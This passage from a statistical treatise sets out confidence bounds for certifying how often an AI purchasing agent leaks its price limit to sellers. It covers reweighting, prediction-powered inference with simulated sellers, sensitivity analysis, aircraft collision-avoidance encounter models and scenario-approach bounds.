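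Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of participants in experiments on risk. The task was to predict the certain amount of money that a person values as highly as a given lottery. When they trained and tested on the same group, two general machine-learning methods had slightly lower errors than the main economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. When they fitted a model on one group and tested it on another, the upper ends of the machine-learning methods' 86% intervals were about twice as high as those of the economic models. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the target group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a machine-learning method called a random forest.

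The intervals overlap, so the economic models do not transfer better in every case. Exchangeability is also debatable, because 30 of the 44 groups come from a single study and probably resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Andrews and colleagues addressed this by treating each of the 14 source papers as one domain, and the machine-learning methods again transferred worse.

The definition of a domain strongly affected the results. Within the 30-group study, where nearly all groups saw the same lotteries, the two kinds of model transferred about equally well. When each lottery counted as its own domain, the economic models had a larger advantage than in the main analysis. For a purchasing agent, this is another reason to sample purchases as well as sellers.

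### When the same sellers help to choose the agent

As with ε-representative samples, a company that tries k variants on the same sellers and deploys the best needs a bound that holds for all k variants at once. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ) in Hoeffding's bound gives one. For 1,000 variants and 60 sellers, this raises the margin from 15.8 to 28.7 points.

Alternatively, the company can choose the agent using some of the sellers and test it on the rest. With 30 sellers for each step, the margin is 22.3 points however many variants the company tried. For an equal split at 95% confidence, separate testing gives a smaller margin than using every seller for both steps whenever there are more than 20 variants. The company has to split the sample by seller, because new negotiations with sellers it used for selection would not be an independent check.

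In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build a deployment test around this separation. They use development cases to choose a policy for human oversight, freeze it, and then check it on cases they have not used. They applied the test to 16 AI systems and 750 medical-record audits. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy without human review, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to meet a reliability target of 76%. The test result applies to the agent together with its oversight policy, so a purchasing company that changed its rule for calling in a human buyer would need to test again.

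A choice among infinitely many options requires a different argument, because k is not finite. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) solve such a problem for auctions in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*. An auction is *incentive compatible* if no bidder can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. Many real auctions are not, and Balcan and colleagues estimate the largest expected gain from misreporting. They use N random samples of the bidders' *types* (their private valuations) and have to consider every possible combination of true value and bid.

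Balcan and colleagues calculate the average gain over the samples for a finite grid of values and bids, and take the highest. The best bid might lie between two grid points, because gains can jump when raising a bid by one cent wins the item. They prove that if the bidders' valuations are spread out enough, only a few of the sampled auctions have a jump within any one small interval, so a fine grid misses little of the possible gain. For a first-price auction of one item, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sampled auctions, and grows with the number of bidders.

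The same reasoning could apply to a purchasing agent with an adjustable setting, such as how quickly it raises its offer. A seller who accepts any offer above a private minimum creates the same kind of jump. If these minimums vary widely, the company could test a grid of settings and extend the bound to the settings in between. If many artificial sellers run on one language model and share a minimum, the jumps may coincide, in which case the argument fails. Balcan and colleagues bound gains averaged over the other bidders' types. They exclude guarantees that must hold for every combination of types, because a worst case cannot be measured by sampling from a distribution.

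*PAC-Bayes* bounds cover agents that learn from the sampled counterparties. The designer specifies a probability distribution over possible behaviours before training, and the bound becomes weaker the further training moves the agent from it. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, used such a bound for a robot that learns to work with partners who change their behaviour. If the robot has trained with N randomly drawn partners, their bound on its expected cost with new partners, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

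average cost in training + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution is from the initial one. N is the number of partners, regardless of how many times the robot interacts with each.

Parekh and Losey tested the bound in a simulated chase in which the other player moves around a circle by a random step size. They trained the robot with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners, then ran it with 1,000 new ones from the same distribution. The robot's cost stayed below the bound each time. This is a weak test because the bound is very loose. At 95% confidence, the bound's square-root term adds 49 points with 10 partners and 26 with 40, even if KL is zero.

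The derivation also has a gap. It treats the robot's policy as fixed and measures KL only for the robot's internal estimates of its partner's strategy. But the policy was trained with the same partners, so the KL term may not account for everything the robot learned from them. Parekh and Losey checked their bound by running the trained robot with 1,000 new partners. Such a test avoids this problem, and Hoeffding's inequality would give it a margin of 3.9 points.

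## Confidence bounds when the sample does not match the deployment population

When a company cannot draw its test sellers from the deployment distribution, its bound has to cover the representativeness error as well as the sampling error. The simplest method is to bound each error separately and add the two bounds. Their failure probabilities also add, as they did when one sample had to serve many versions of the agent. If one bound fails at most 4% of the time and the other at most 1%, their sum holds with 95% confidence. Adding the failure probabilities this way is called the *union bound*, and it works even if the errors are related.

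Cai and colleagues use the rule to cover a series of updates to an agent, where each update depends on the ones before it. If a purchasing company expects to update its agent ten times and wants 95% confidence that all ten certificates are true, it can allow each a failure probability of 0.5%. Hoeffding's margin is then about a third wider than for a single certificate at 95% confidence.

If the company assumes that leak rates within a seller type vary by at most 6 points, the 95% confidence level applies only if that assumption is true. The assumption is either true or false, so the company does not set aside any of the 5% failure probability for it.

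### Reweighting the seller test

If the company knows each seller type's share of the deployment population, and its tested sellers of each type are a random draw from the deployment sellers of that type, it can weight each seller's leak rate by the density ratio for that type (0.57, 1.5 or 3). As before, this raises the estimate from 2.8% to 5.8% and removes the representativeness error.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few sellers. Leslie Kish's formula for the *effective sample size* gives the number of equally weighted sellers that would provide the same precision, if results vary equally in every type:

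(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 60² / 94.7 ≈ 38

Hoeffding's inequality also has a version for weighted averages. If type h has a share W(h) in deployment and n(h) tested sellers, the mean of v under D is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most:

weighted average + √[(ln(1/δ)/2) × Σ W(h)²/n(h)]

The sum over types is 0.0263, or 1/38, so the margin is the same as in the ordinary Hoeffding bound with 38 sellers instead of 60. At 95% confidence, the margin is 19.9 points and the upper bound is 25.7%. The earlier bound of 18.6% was lower but applied only to the mix of sellers in the test.

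A single inequality for the whole average gives a much tighter bound here than the union bound. If the company bounded each type's leak rate separately, with a third of the failure probability for each, the weighted total of the bounds would be 44.5%. Adding separate bounds allows for all three samples being unlucky at once, which is very unlikely when the samples are independent.

### Six sellers with 30% of the weight

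Each of the six probing sellers has 5% of the weight in the reweighted average, compared with about 1% for each easygoing seller. Suppose that one in six of all probing sellers extracts the price limit in 90% of negotiations and the others never do. The average rate for probing sellers is then 15%, but a third of random samples of six would include none of the sellers who extract the limit. In those samples the reweighted estimate would be about 1.3%, when the true rate is 5.8%.

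Testing more sellers of the other types would help little, because the Hoeffding bound could not fall below 20.8% even with an unlimited number of easygoing and hard-bargaining sellers. The table compares several ways to choose the sample. Its last column assumes that all sellers of a type have the same leak probability.

| Sellers tested (easygoing / hard-bargaining / probing) | Effective sample size | Hoeffding upper bound | Standard deviation of the estimate |
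|---|---|---|---|
| 42 / 12 / 6 | 38 | 25.7% | 0.66 points |
| 48 / 12 / 6 | 39 | 25.5% | 0.66 points |
| 42 / 12 / 12 | 53 | 22.6% | 0.49 points |
| 24 / 18 / 18 | 60 | 21.6% | 0.41 points |
| 12 / 16 / 32 | 46 | 23.9% | 0.36 points |

Adding six probing sellers to the test lowers the bound by 3.1 points, while adding six easygoing ones lowers it by 0.2. For a fixed total of 60 sellers, the Hoeffding bound is lowest when the test has the same mix as deployment. All sellers then have equal weight, so the company can also use the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality directly, which reduces the bound from 21.6% to 16.1%.

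The last row follows *Neyman allocation*, which tests each type in proportion to its deployment share times the standard deviation of its results. Probing sellers have the most variable results, so they make up more than half of this sample. This sample gives the most precise estimate in the table despite its smaller effective sample size, because Kish's formula, like the Hoeffding bound, ignores differences in variability between types. A company can't know these standard deviations in advance, but a small pilot test would give rough values.

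### When the deployment shares are estimates

The company may have to estimate the shares by classifying a random sample of K past negotiations, and the errors in those estimates add another term to the bound. If each of the K negotiations is assigned the true mean leak rate of its seller's type, the average of these K numbers is what reweighting with the estimated shares would give if the leak rates were known exactly. Its expected value is the mean under the true shares, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)). The test and the past negotiations must be independent of each other.

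The company also has to allow for differences between test and deployment within each type, which the partition bound limited to 2.8 points. For the original sample of 60 sellers and K = 1,000, the complete bound is:

| Source | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted average | – | 5.8 points |
| Random choice of sellers and outcomes | 4% | 20.6 points |
| Deployment shares estimated from 1,000 negotiations | 1% | 4.8 points |
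| Differences within types | Assumed limit | 2.8 points |
| Total | 5% | 34.0% |

With 10,000 past negotiations, the third contribution would fall to 1.5 points. The exact division of the failure probability matters little, since an even split of 2.5% each would raise the total by about 1 point. In general, giving most of the failure probability to the largest source of error keeps the total smaller.

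Collecting more records does not correct classification errors. If a classifier labels a tenth of probing negotiations as easygoing, the estimated probing share falls from 30% to 27% and the reweighted leak rate from 5.8% to 5.4%. The company could estimate this error by having people check a random sample of the labels, and the bound would then need a separate term for it.

### Correcting simulated sellers with real ones

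Artificial sellers are much cheaper to test than real ones, but a test on them alone measures the leak rate in the simulation. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for predictions from machine-learning models, and researchers have since applied it to simulated tests of robots. For the purchasing agent, the steps would be:

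1. Draw 3,060 sellers at random from the deployment distribution, for example from purchasing records.
2. Build a simulated twin of each seller by the same procedure, perhaps by giving a language model the seller's past messages.
3. Run the agent against all the twins.
4. Choose 60 of the sellers at random and also run the agent against the real ones.
5. Average the leak rate over the 3,000 twins without a real test, then add the average difference between real and simulated leak rates in the 60 pairs.

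If the average leak rate is 4.0% across the 3,000 twins, and in the 60 pairs it is 3.5% for the twins and 5.5% for the real sellers, the correction is 2.0 points and the estimate is 6.0%.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulation is. If the twins' leak rate is too low on average, the average difference in the pairs is expected to be too high by the same amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that their formula for a mean is the *difference estimator* from survey sampling, where statisticians have long used predictions as auxiliary data.

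They compared the combined method with using real data alone and with treating predictions as if they were real data. In one application, they estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms from human labels and a computer-vision model's predictions. Showing that the share was above 20% took 189 human labels with the combined method and 449 with real data alone. Intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value in every application, so certifying an agent on artificial sellers without a correction is risky.

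#### When simulation improves precision

The variance of the combined estimate is the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences divided by n, the number of pairs, plus the variance of the simulated results divided by N, the number of additional twins. With many twins, the first term dominates. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have the same variance, this requires a correlation between them above about 0.5.

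The original method can be less precise than using real data alone when the simulated results predict the real ones poorly. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every simulated result, both in the large sample and in the pairs, by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the real results, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. *PPI++* selects λ from the data.

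The table shows how many real sellers would give the same precision as 60 pairs and 3,000 additional twins, assuming equal variances.

| Correlation between real and simulated leak rates | Equivalent real sellers, λ = 1 | Equivalent real sellers, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 273 | 291 |
| 0.72 | 103 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 49 | 71 |
| 0 | 30 | 60 |

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. In their first experiment, they took an arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and measured how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They then built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and repeated the trials in simulation. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 additional simulated objects,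 the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real trials alone would have required.

They then tested a more general robot policy in two settings. In the first, where the correlation was 0.59, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. In the second, where it was about −0.05, none of their methods was better than real trials alone. There the robot performed well on most objects, and the simulation did not capture the small differences that remained. A purchasing company could have the same problem with an agent that rarely leaks, because there would be little variation between sellers for the simulation to predict.

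A low correlation may be partly due to chance in individual trials. Badithela and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging many simulated runs with slightly different starting positions for each real trial. A company could similarly run hundreds of negotiations with each twin at little cost and average the results. This would remove most of the noise from the simulated results, though it would not make the twin more realistic.

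#### Guaranteed bounds and rare leaks

A confidence interval for the combined estimate has to account for uncertainty in both the average difference and the average over the additional twins. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an interval for each, divide the failure probability between them and add the intervals. Badithela and colleagues suggest giving about 90% of the failure probability to the differences, since real tests are scarce and simulated ones are not. In case the simulator is poor, they also calculate an interval from the real tests alone, giving three quarters of the failure probability to the combined interval and one quarter to the real-only interval.

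These methods give valid intervals for any sample size, but they may not help when an agent rarely leaks. A real leak rate lies between 0 and 1, while the difference between a real and a simulated rate lies between −1 and 1, so a guaranteed bound must allow for twice the range. With 60 pairs, Hoeffding's margin would be about 32 points for the differences, compared with 15.8 for the real sellers alone. The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when variance is low, but it has a similar problem. With 600 real sellers drawn from the deployment mix and a correlation of 0.72, its margin is about 2.2 points for the real results and 3.5 points for the differences. Badithela and colleagues used a tighter method, and their robot scores varied much more than low leak rates would, so their savings are a poor guide to what a purchasing company could expect.

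They also tried an interval based on *control variates*, another way to use simulated results to reduce variance. Its formula relies on a variance estimate that can be wrong in small samples. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the interval's coverage (how often it contains the true value) could get worse as they added simulations, so a narrower interval would not necessarily be an improvement.

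#### Conditions for a valid correction

The 60 real sellers must come from the same population as the additional twins. If the company matched 60 real sellers to careful copies but invented 3,000 other personas from scratch, the correction would measure the error of the copies and provide little information about the personas. Badithela and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed, so they took additional objects from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. Their guarantee assumes that both sets represent the same distribution.

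If the real sellers are volunteers, the correction estimates the simulator's error for volunteers. The company can reweight the differences by seller type, as it did with leak rates, but it has to make the same assumption about unrecorded features. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of the correction for samples that differ in recorded features. They tested it on US census data, after changing the ratio of men to women between the labelled and unlabelled samples. It reduced the number of labels needed from 282 to 177.

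The company must also avoid tuning its simulator on the 60 sellers it uses for the correction, because the twins would match those sellers better than they match others. It could tune on 30 and correct with the other 30. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the real data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so every real result contributes to both tuning and correction. In its experiments, this gave narrower intervals than a simple split while approximately keeping the intended confidence level.

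### How wrong the weights can be before the certificate fails

Reweighting by type does not correct for unrecorded features that affect both who takes part and how often the agent leaks. The same problem arises in causal inference when an unrecorded trait affects both who receives a treatment and how well they do. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong the effect of such a feature would have to be to change the conclusion, without estimating the actual effect.

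Γ is a convenient measure of how much the tested sellers differ from those in deployment. It is the largest density ratio between the two groups after the company adjusts for type. If Γ is 1, the two groups have the same distribution within each type.

A larger test might use 3,000 sellers in the deployment mix and find an average leak rate of 5.8%. The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 6.9% when Γ is 1. Since no seller can count more than Γ times as much in deployment as in the test, the general bound is Γ × 6.9%.

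The true limit depends on how leaks are distributed among sellers. Suppose a quarter of the probing sellers are skilled negotiators who get the price limit 36% of the time, while the rest get it 8% of the time. The average is still 15%, but the company has not recorded which sellers are skilled. If skilled negotiators were more common in deployment, the leak rate would rise as shown in the second column.

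| Γ | Highest possible leak rate, if all rates were known | Bound from the test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 1.25 | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 12.1% | 27.6% |

If the company has to certify a leak rate of at most 10%, its certificate fails once Γ exceeds about 1.45, the *breakdown ratio*. This ratio would be 3 if the company knew every seller's leak rate exactly. It is lower here because the simple bound allows for sampling error and treats every leak as if it came from sellers who will be more common in deployment. A bound that used the individual leak rates could be tighter.

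Again, sellers who had no chance of entering the test need a separate allowance. If the agent might leak to them every time, the 10% certificate would fail once they made up more than 3.3% of negotiations, even with Γ = 1 for the rest. The company should therefore report this figure as well.

#### Who can justify the ratio

The leak results cannot show that Γ is below 1.45, but records of how the company recruited sellers can help. Suppose the company invited sellers at random from its purchasing records and 60% of each type agreed to take part. A kind of seller that agrees with probability a is then 0.6/a times as common in deployment as in the test. The certificate still holds if every kind of seller agreed at least 41% of the time. An agreement rate is easier to discuss than an abstract ratio, and the company can investigate it by offering a higher payment to some of the sellers who refused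 and testing those who accept.

Recorded features give a rough idea of how large the ratio could be for unobserved ones. Recruitment for the original test produced a ratio of 3 for probing, which the company could observe, so it would need a good reason to claim that no unobserved feature has a ratio above 1.45.

The company benefits from choosing a low Γ, so its judgement is weak evidence. A marketplace operator can judge better because it can see which sellers declined to take part and how much business they do. If nobody can justify a single value, the company can publish the whole table with its breakdown ratio, so that a supplier or regulator who considers 1.5 too optimistic can read the bound for 2.

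### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has used similar methods for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. TCAS is the evaluated agent, like the purchasing agent, and the other aircraft is the counterparty. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

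Near collisions are too rare for testers to rely on recorded cases alone. Engineers therefore use radar records to fit an *encounter model*, a probability distribution over how two aircraft approach each other, and generate as many realistic encounters from it as they need. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for the US aviation authority using nine months of data from more than 120 radars. The model covers encounters in which both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is normally in contact with air traffic control.

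Choosing variables involves the same compromise as dividing sellers into types. In *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain that a model with too few variables blurs important features of encounters, while irrelevant variables waste data. In a related model for aircraft outside air traffic control, they used a statistical score to choose which variables depend on each other. The chosen version has 9,296 parameters, compared with 16 if no variable depends on any other and more than 7 million if every possible dependency is included.

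#### Oversampling dangerous encounters

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar used the US model to compare two versions of the software. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of the model's encounters end in a near collision. A direct sample of 500,000 encounters would therefore contain about 1,500 near collisions without TCAS but only about 24 if both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed its instructions.

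They used *importance sampling* to obtain more cases. In 95% of their sampled encounters, the planned horizontal distance at the closest point was under 500 feet, and in 47.5% the planned vertical distance was under 100 feet. About 45% of the sample therefore met both conditions. To correct for this oversampling, they weighted each encounter by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampling scheme. Encounters that met both conditions had an average weight of roughly 1/150. The weighted estimate of the near-collision rate converged to the same value as an estimate from a million direct samples, but needed far fewer encounters.

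Unequal weights improved precision in the aircraft test but reduced it in the original seller test. The seller test included too few of the cases that cause most leaks and gave them high weights. The aircraft test oversampled the encounters that cause near collisions, so these had low weights and the high weights went to encounters that almost never end badly. A purchasing company that wants to oversample should therefore favour the sellers it considers most dangerous. It must still give every kind of seller some chance of selection, as Espindle and colleagues did by keeping a nonzero probability for every possible distance.

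#### The same software under two encounter models

Espindle and colleagues measured performance with the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. They compared their results with earlier ones from a European model based on radar data from southern England and France. For version 7.0 of the software:

| Encounter | US model | European model |
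|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS but one pilot does not respond | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

The same software had a risk ratio about twice as high under the European model in two of the three cases. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to climbing and descending aircraft, whose future altitude is harder for TCAS to estimate. In the US encounters, 60% to 75% of aircraft were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones.

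In their results, when only one aircraft had TCAS, the US risk ratio was 10.81% if the other aircraft was flying level and 16.10% if it was not. If near collisions without TCAS are equally likely in both groups, reweighting these figures to 35% level flight, the lowest European share, gives only 14.2%. Most of the gap to 23.1% must therefore come from other differences between the airspaces or the models, so adjusting the US result for level flight alone would still have left a large error.

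The comparison between software versions depended less on the model. The change that both studies tested reduced risk under both models when only one aircraft had TCAS or when one pilot failed to respond. When both pilots responded, the risk ratio hardly changed. A test can therefore support a choice between versions better than it can certify either version's failure rate.

The unit of measurement also matters. US aircraft had about seven times as many encounters per flight hour as European ones, a difference that is reflected in an estimate of near collisions per flight hour but not in a risk ratio. Similarly, an agent with a constant leak rate per negotiation will leak seven times as often per month if it conducts seven times as many negotiations.

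#### Limits of the radar records

Lincoln Laboratory could check its model against independent records. Espindle and colleagues examined 10,702 flight paths from encounters near busy airports in which TCAS had issued instructions. Below 18,000 feet, 60% to 70% of the aircraft were flying level, a share similar to the model's. This supports one feature of the model in one kind of airspace, but it does not show that the model is equally accurate about the combinations of features that lead to near collisions.

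Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their radar data cover almost exclusively crewed aircraft, so applying their model to uncrewed aircraft requires special care. They expect the model to remain suitable if air traffic control treats uncrewed aircraft like crewed ones and the aircraft respond in the same way. Otherwise, the model needs adjusting. A company that builds its seller model from negotiations with people would similarly have to ask whether the model still fits when suppliers start to use AI agents.

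Pilot behaviour is another source of error. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that existing simulations gave pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter. This can understate the collision risk where pilots are less likely to respond. They used radar recordings to build a model in which the response depends on the encounter. A test of a purchasing agent that can call in a human buyer has the same weakness if it assumes buyers respond equally reliably to every seller.

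## Guarantees about the worst counterparty

The bounds so far limit how often an agent fails across a population. A company that would be ruined by one leak needs a limit on the agent's result with every seller, which a small violation share does not provide. If at most 1% of 10,000 sellers are above the 10% threshold, up to 100 of them could still obtain the price limit in every negotiation.

### Why a random sample does not bound the maximum

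Two hypothetical markets have 10,000 sellers each. In the first, no seller's v(c) is above 10%. The second is identical except that one seller always obtains the limit. A random sample of 299 sellers, the number the zero-failure rule requires to certify a violation share of 1%, has a 3% chance of including that seller. If the sample omits that seller, the test results look the same in both markets.

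Suppose the company calculates a limit on the worst value from the test results, using a rule that must be correct in at least 95% of samples. Any limit below 100% is false in the second market, so the rule can give such a limit there in at most 5% of samples. The results from the two markets differ only in the 3% of samples that include the dangerous seller, so the rule can give a limit below 100% in at most 8% of samples from the first market. It would therefore rarely give a useful limit, even for a safe market. To have a 95% chance of including the dangerous seller, the company would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 sellers. In an open market with no fixed number of sellers, no sample is large enough to guarantee that chance.

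### The covering bound

The smoothness assumption behind the Wasserstein bound, that v(c) changes by at most L per unit of behavioural distance, can also limit the worst value. Suppose that every seller in the deployment class lies within a distance r of at least one tested seller. For any seller c, let c′ be the nearest tested seller. Then v(c) is at most v(c′) + L × r, and v(c′) is no higher than the highest tested value, so:

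worst v(c) in the class ≤ highest tested v(c) + L × r

The bound does not depend on D, and the company can choose its test sellers by hand, as long as they leave no gap wider than r allows.

In the earlier example, the tested sellers asked about the buyer's budget in 0%, 10% and 50% of their messages and had leak rates of 1%, 3% and 15%. If the class contains only sellers between 0% and 50%, the one farthest from its nearest tested seller is at 30%, so r is 20. With L = 0.3, the worst leak rate is at most 15% + 0.3 × 20 = 21%.

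The company can tighten this by calculating a separate limit for each possible seller. The seller at 30% can have a leak rate of at most 9%, because it is 20 units from the hard-bargaining sellers at 3%. The highest limit across all positions is 15%.

| L | Simple bound, sellers up to 50% | Tighter bound, sellers up to 50% | Bound if some sellers ask in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 15% | 30% |
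| 1 | 35% | 29% | 65% |
| 3 | 75% | 69% | 100% |

These figures assume that the company knows each tested v(c) exactly. In practice it needs an upper limit for each of the 60 sellers, and all 60 limits must hold at once. If it divides the 5% failure probability equally among them, a seller with no leaks in 50 negotiations could still have a leak probability as high as 13.2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 706 negotiations without a leak for each seller. A worst-case bound therefore depends on repeated negotiations with the same sellers, even though they add little to an estimate of the mean.

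### Justifying the distance, L and r

The distance has to separate sellers whom the agent treats differently. A distance based on general style failed to do this in the auditor example. The company could avoid some of this problem by restricting what sellers can send. If the agent receives only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, a distance based on the sequence of those values takes into account everything the agent can react to.

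With another choice of distance, L can be proved for any agent. The distance d between two sellers is the largest total variation distance between their probabilities for the next message, taken over every point a negotiation can reach. If each seller sends at most T messages, the two negotiations can be coupled so that the chance they ever diverge is at most T × d. The sellers' values therefore differ by at most T × d, so L = T. For 20 messages and a distance of 0.01, the difference is at most 20 percentage points.

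This distance suits sellers that run the same program with slightly different random choices. It is useless for two sellers who word the same offer differently, because their distance is 1. A coarser distance would treat them as close, but then the value of L is unproven and the company must argue for it from the agent's design.

The number of test sellers needed for a given r grows quickly with the number of behavioural features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any feature, and r is 0.1. Covering one feature takes five sellers, three features take 125, and ten take almost 10 million. Admission rules can make r easier to justify, for example if a marketplace accepts only a few approved negotiating programs.

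Random sampling can show that most of the class lies within r of the tested sellers, but not that all of it does. If 299 randomly drawn sellers all lie within r of the tested ones, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the class lies farther away. The covering bound then applies only to the rest of the class, so the result is again a bound on the violation share.

A violation share limits the worst value if dangerous sellers always have similar sellers around them. Suppose at least 1% of the class lies within a distance of 20 of any given seller, and L is 0.3. If a seller had a leak rate above 16%, its neighbours would all have rates above 10%, so at least 1% of the class would exceed 10%. Certifying a violation share below 1% would therefore rule out such a seller. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* examines how the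 probability of a violation relates to its size in optimisation problems. The assumption is weakest for a seller who has invented a new trick and has no neighbours yet.

### How many random draws reach every kind of seller

A company may be willing to assume that sellers come in a limited number of kinds, none of them very rare, without being able to tell the kinds apart before a test. If a kind makes up at least a share p of the population, n independent draws miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With K kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most K times this, so the company reaches every kind with probability 1 − δ if:

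n ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − p)

For 20 kinds that each make up at least 2%, at 95% confidence, this gives 297 draws.

| Kinds | Smallest share of any kind | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 117 |
| 20 | 2% | 297 |
| 50 | 2% | 342 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5,989 |

The number of sellers needed depends mostly on how rare the rarest kind is, and adding more kinds increases it only slightly. If the company could recognise the kinds in advance, it would need only 20 sellers, one of each kind.

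Sampling every kind of seller supports a worst-case claim only if one member of each kind can represent the others. If sellers of the same kind are always within r of each other, 297 draws satisfy the covering condition with 95% probability. The sample cannot rule out rarer kinds, because a further kind that makes up 0.1% of sellers would be absent from 74% of samples of this size.

### Tuning the agent on the tested sellers

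A company that finds a weakness will usually fix it, and the sellers who revealed it then no longer provide an independent check. The *scenario approach* from control engineering bounds the violation share in this situation. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, considered a designer who picks the best solution that meets a requirement in N randomly drawn cases. They showed that this solution fails in only a small portion of all possible cases if N is large enough. The designer must be able to draw cases but, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out, does not need to know their distribution.

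Suppose the purchasing agent has one adjustable setting, its level of caution, and each seller has a minimum level that keeps v(c) at or below 10%. The company chooses the lowest level that works for all 60 tested sellers. For a new seller, v(c) exceeds 10% only if that seller requires more caution than any of those 60. The chance that more than a share ε of the market's sellers require more than the chosen level is at most (1 − ε)⁶⁰, as in the zero-failure rule.

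For d settings, the theorem of Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, gives:

P(violation share > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i sellers from N. The right side is the probability of fewer than d violations in N independent draws if each draw has probability ε of being a violation. Tuning d settings therefore requires as large a sample as testing a fixed agent and allowing up to d − 1 violations.

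| Settings tuned | Sellers needed for a violation share of 5% | Sellers needed for 1% | Bound with 60 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 93 | 473 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 124 | 628 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 181 | 913 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 311 | 1,568 | 24.7% |

The drawback arises because a few sellers determine the settings. These sellers are the *support scenarios*, the cases whose removal would change the solution, and there can be at most d of them. The agent does well with them because the company adjusted it to them, so their good results are weak evidence of how it will do with others.

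The theorem requires a convex problem, so if two combinations of settings are acceptable for a seller, every mixture of them must be acceptable too. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists a unique solution for every sample as another standard assumption. According to *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), the main proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios. Without convexity, that number can be much larger, and *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) mentions an extreme case in which every scenario is a support scenario. Rewriting a language model's instructions is not a convex problem, so the table does not apply to it.

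Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to any procedure that turns a sample into a decision. A simple bound of this type follows from the union bound. Suppose the tuned agent meets the limit with all N sellers, and the company would have arrived at the same agent by running its tuning procedure on only k of them. The other N − k then act as a fresh test. Allowing for every possible choice of the k sellers, and for every value of k, the violation share is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most:

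1 − [δ / (N × C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k))

With 600 sellers and 95% confidence, this bound is 6.0% if five sellers determined the final agent and 27.7% if 50 did. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) uses the term *complexity* for the size of the smallest group that determines the result. Finding that group can be very slow, because it may require removing sellers one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal. A larger group that also determines the agent still gives a valid but weaker bound. An automatic tuning program with fixed random choices can be rerun in this way, but an engineer who rewrites the instructions after each leak probably could not repeat the same edits from a smaller set of sellers.

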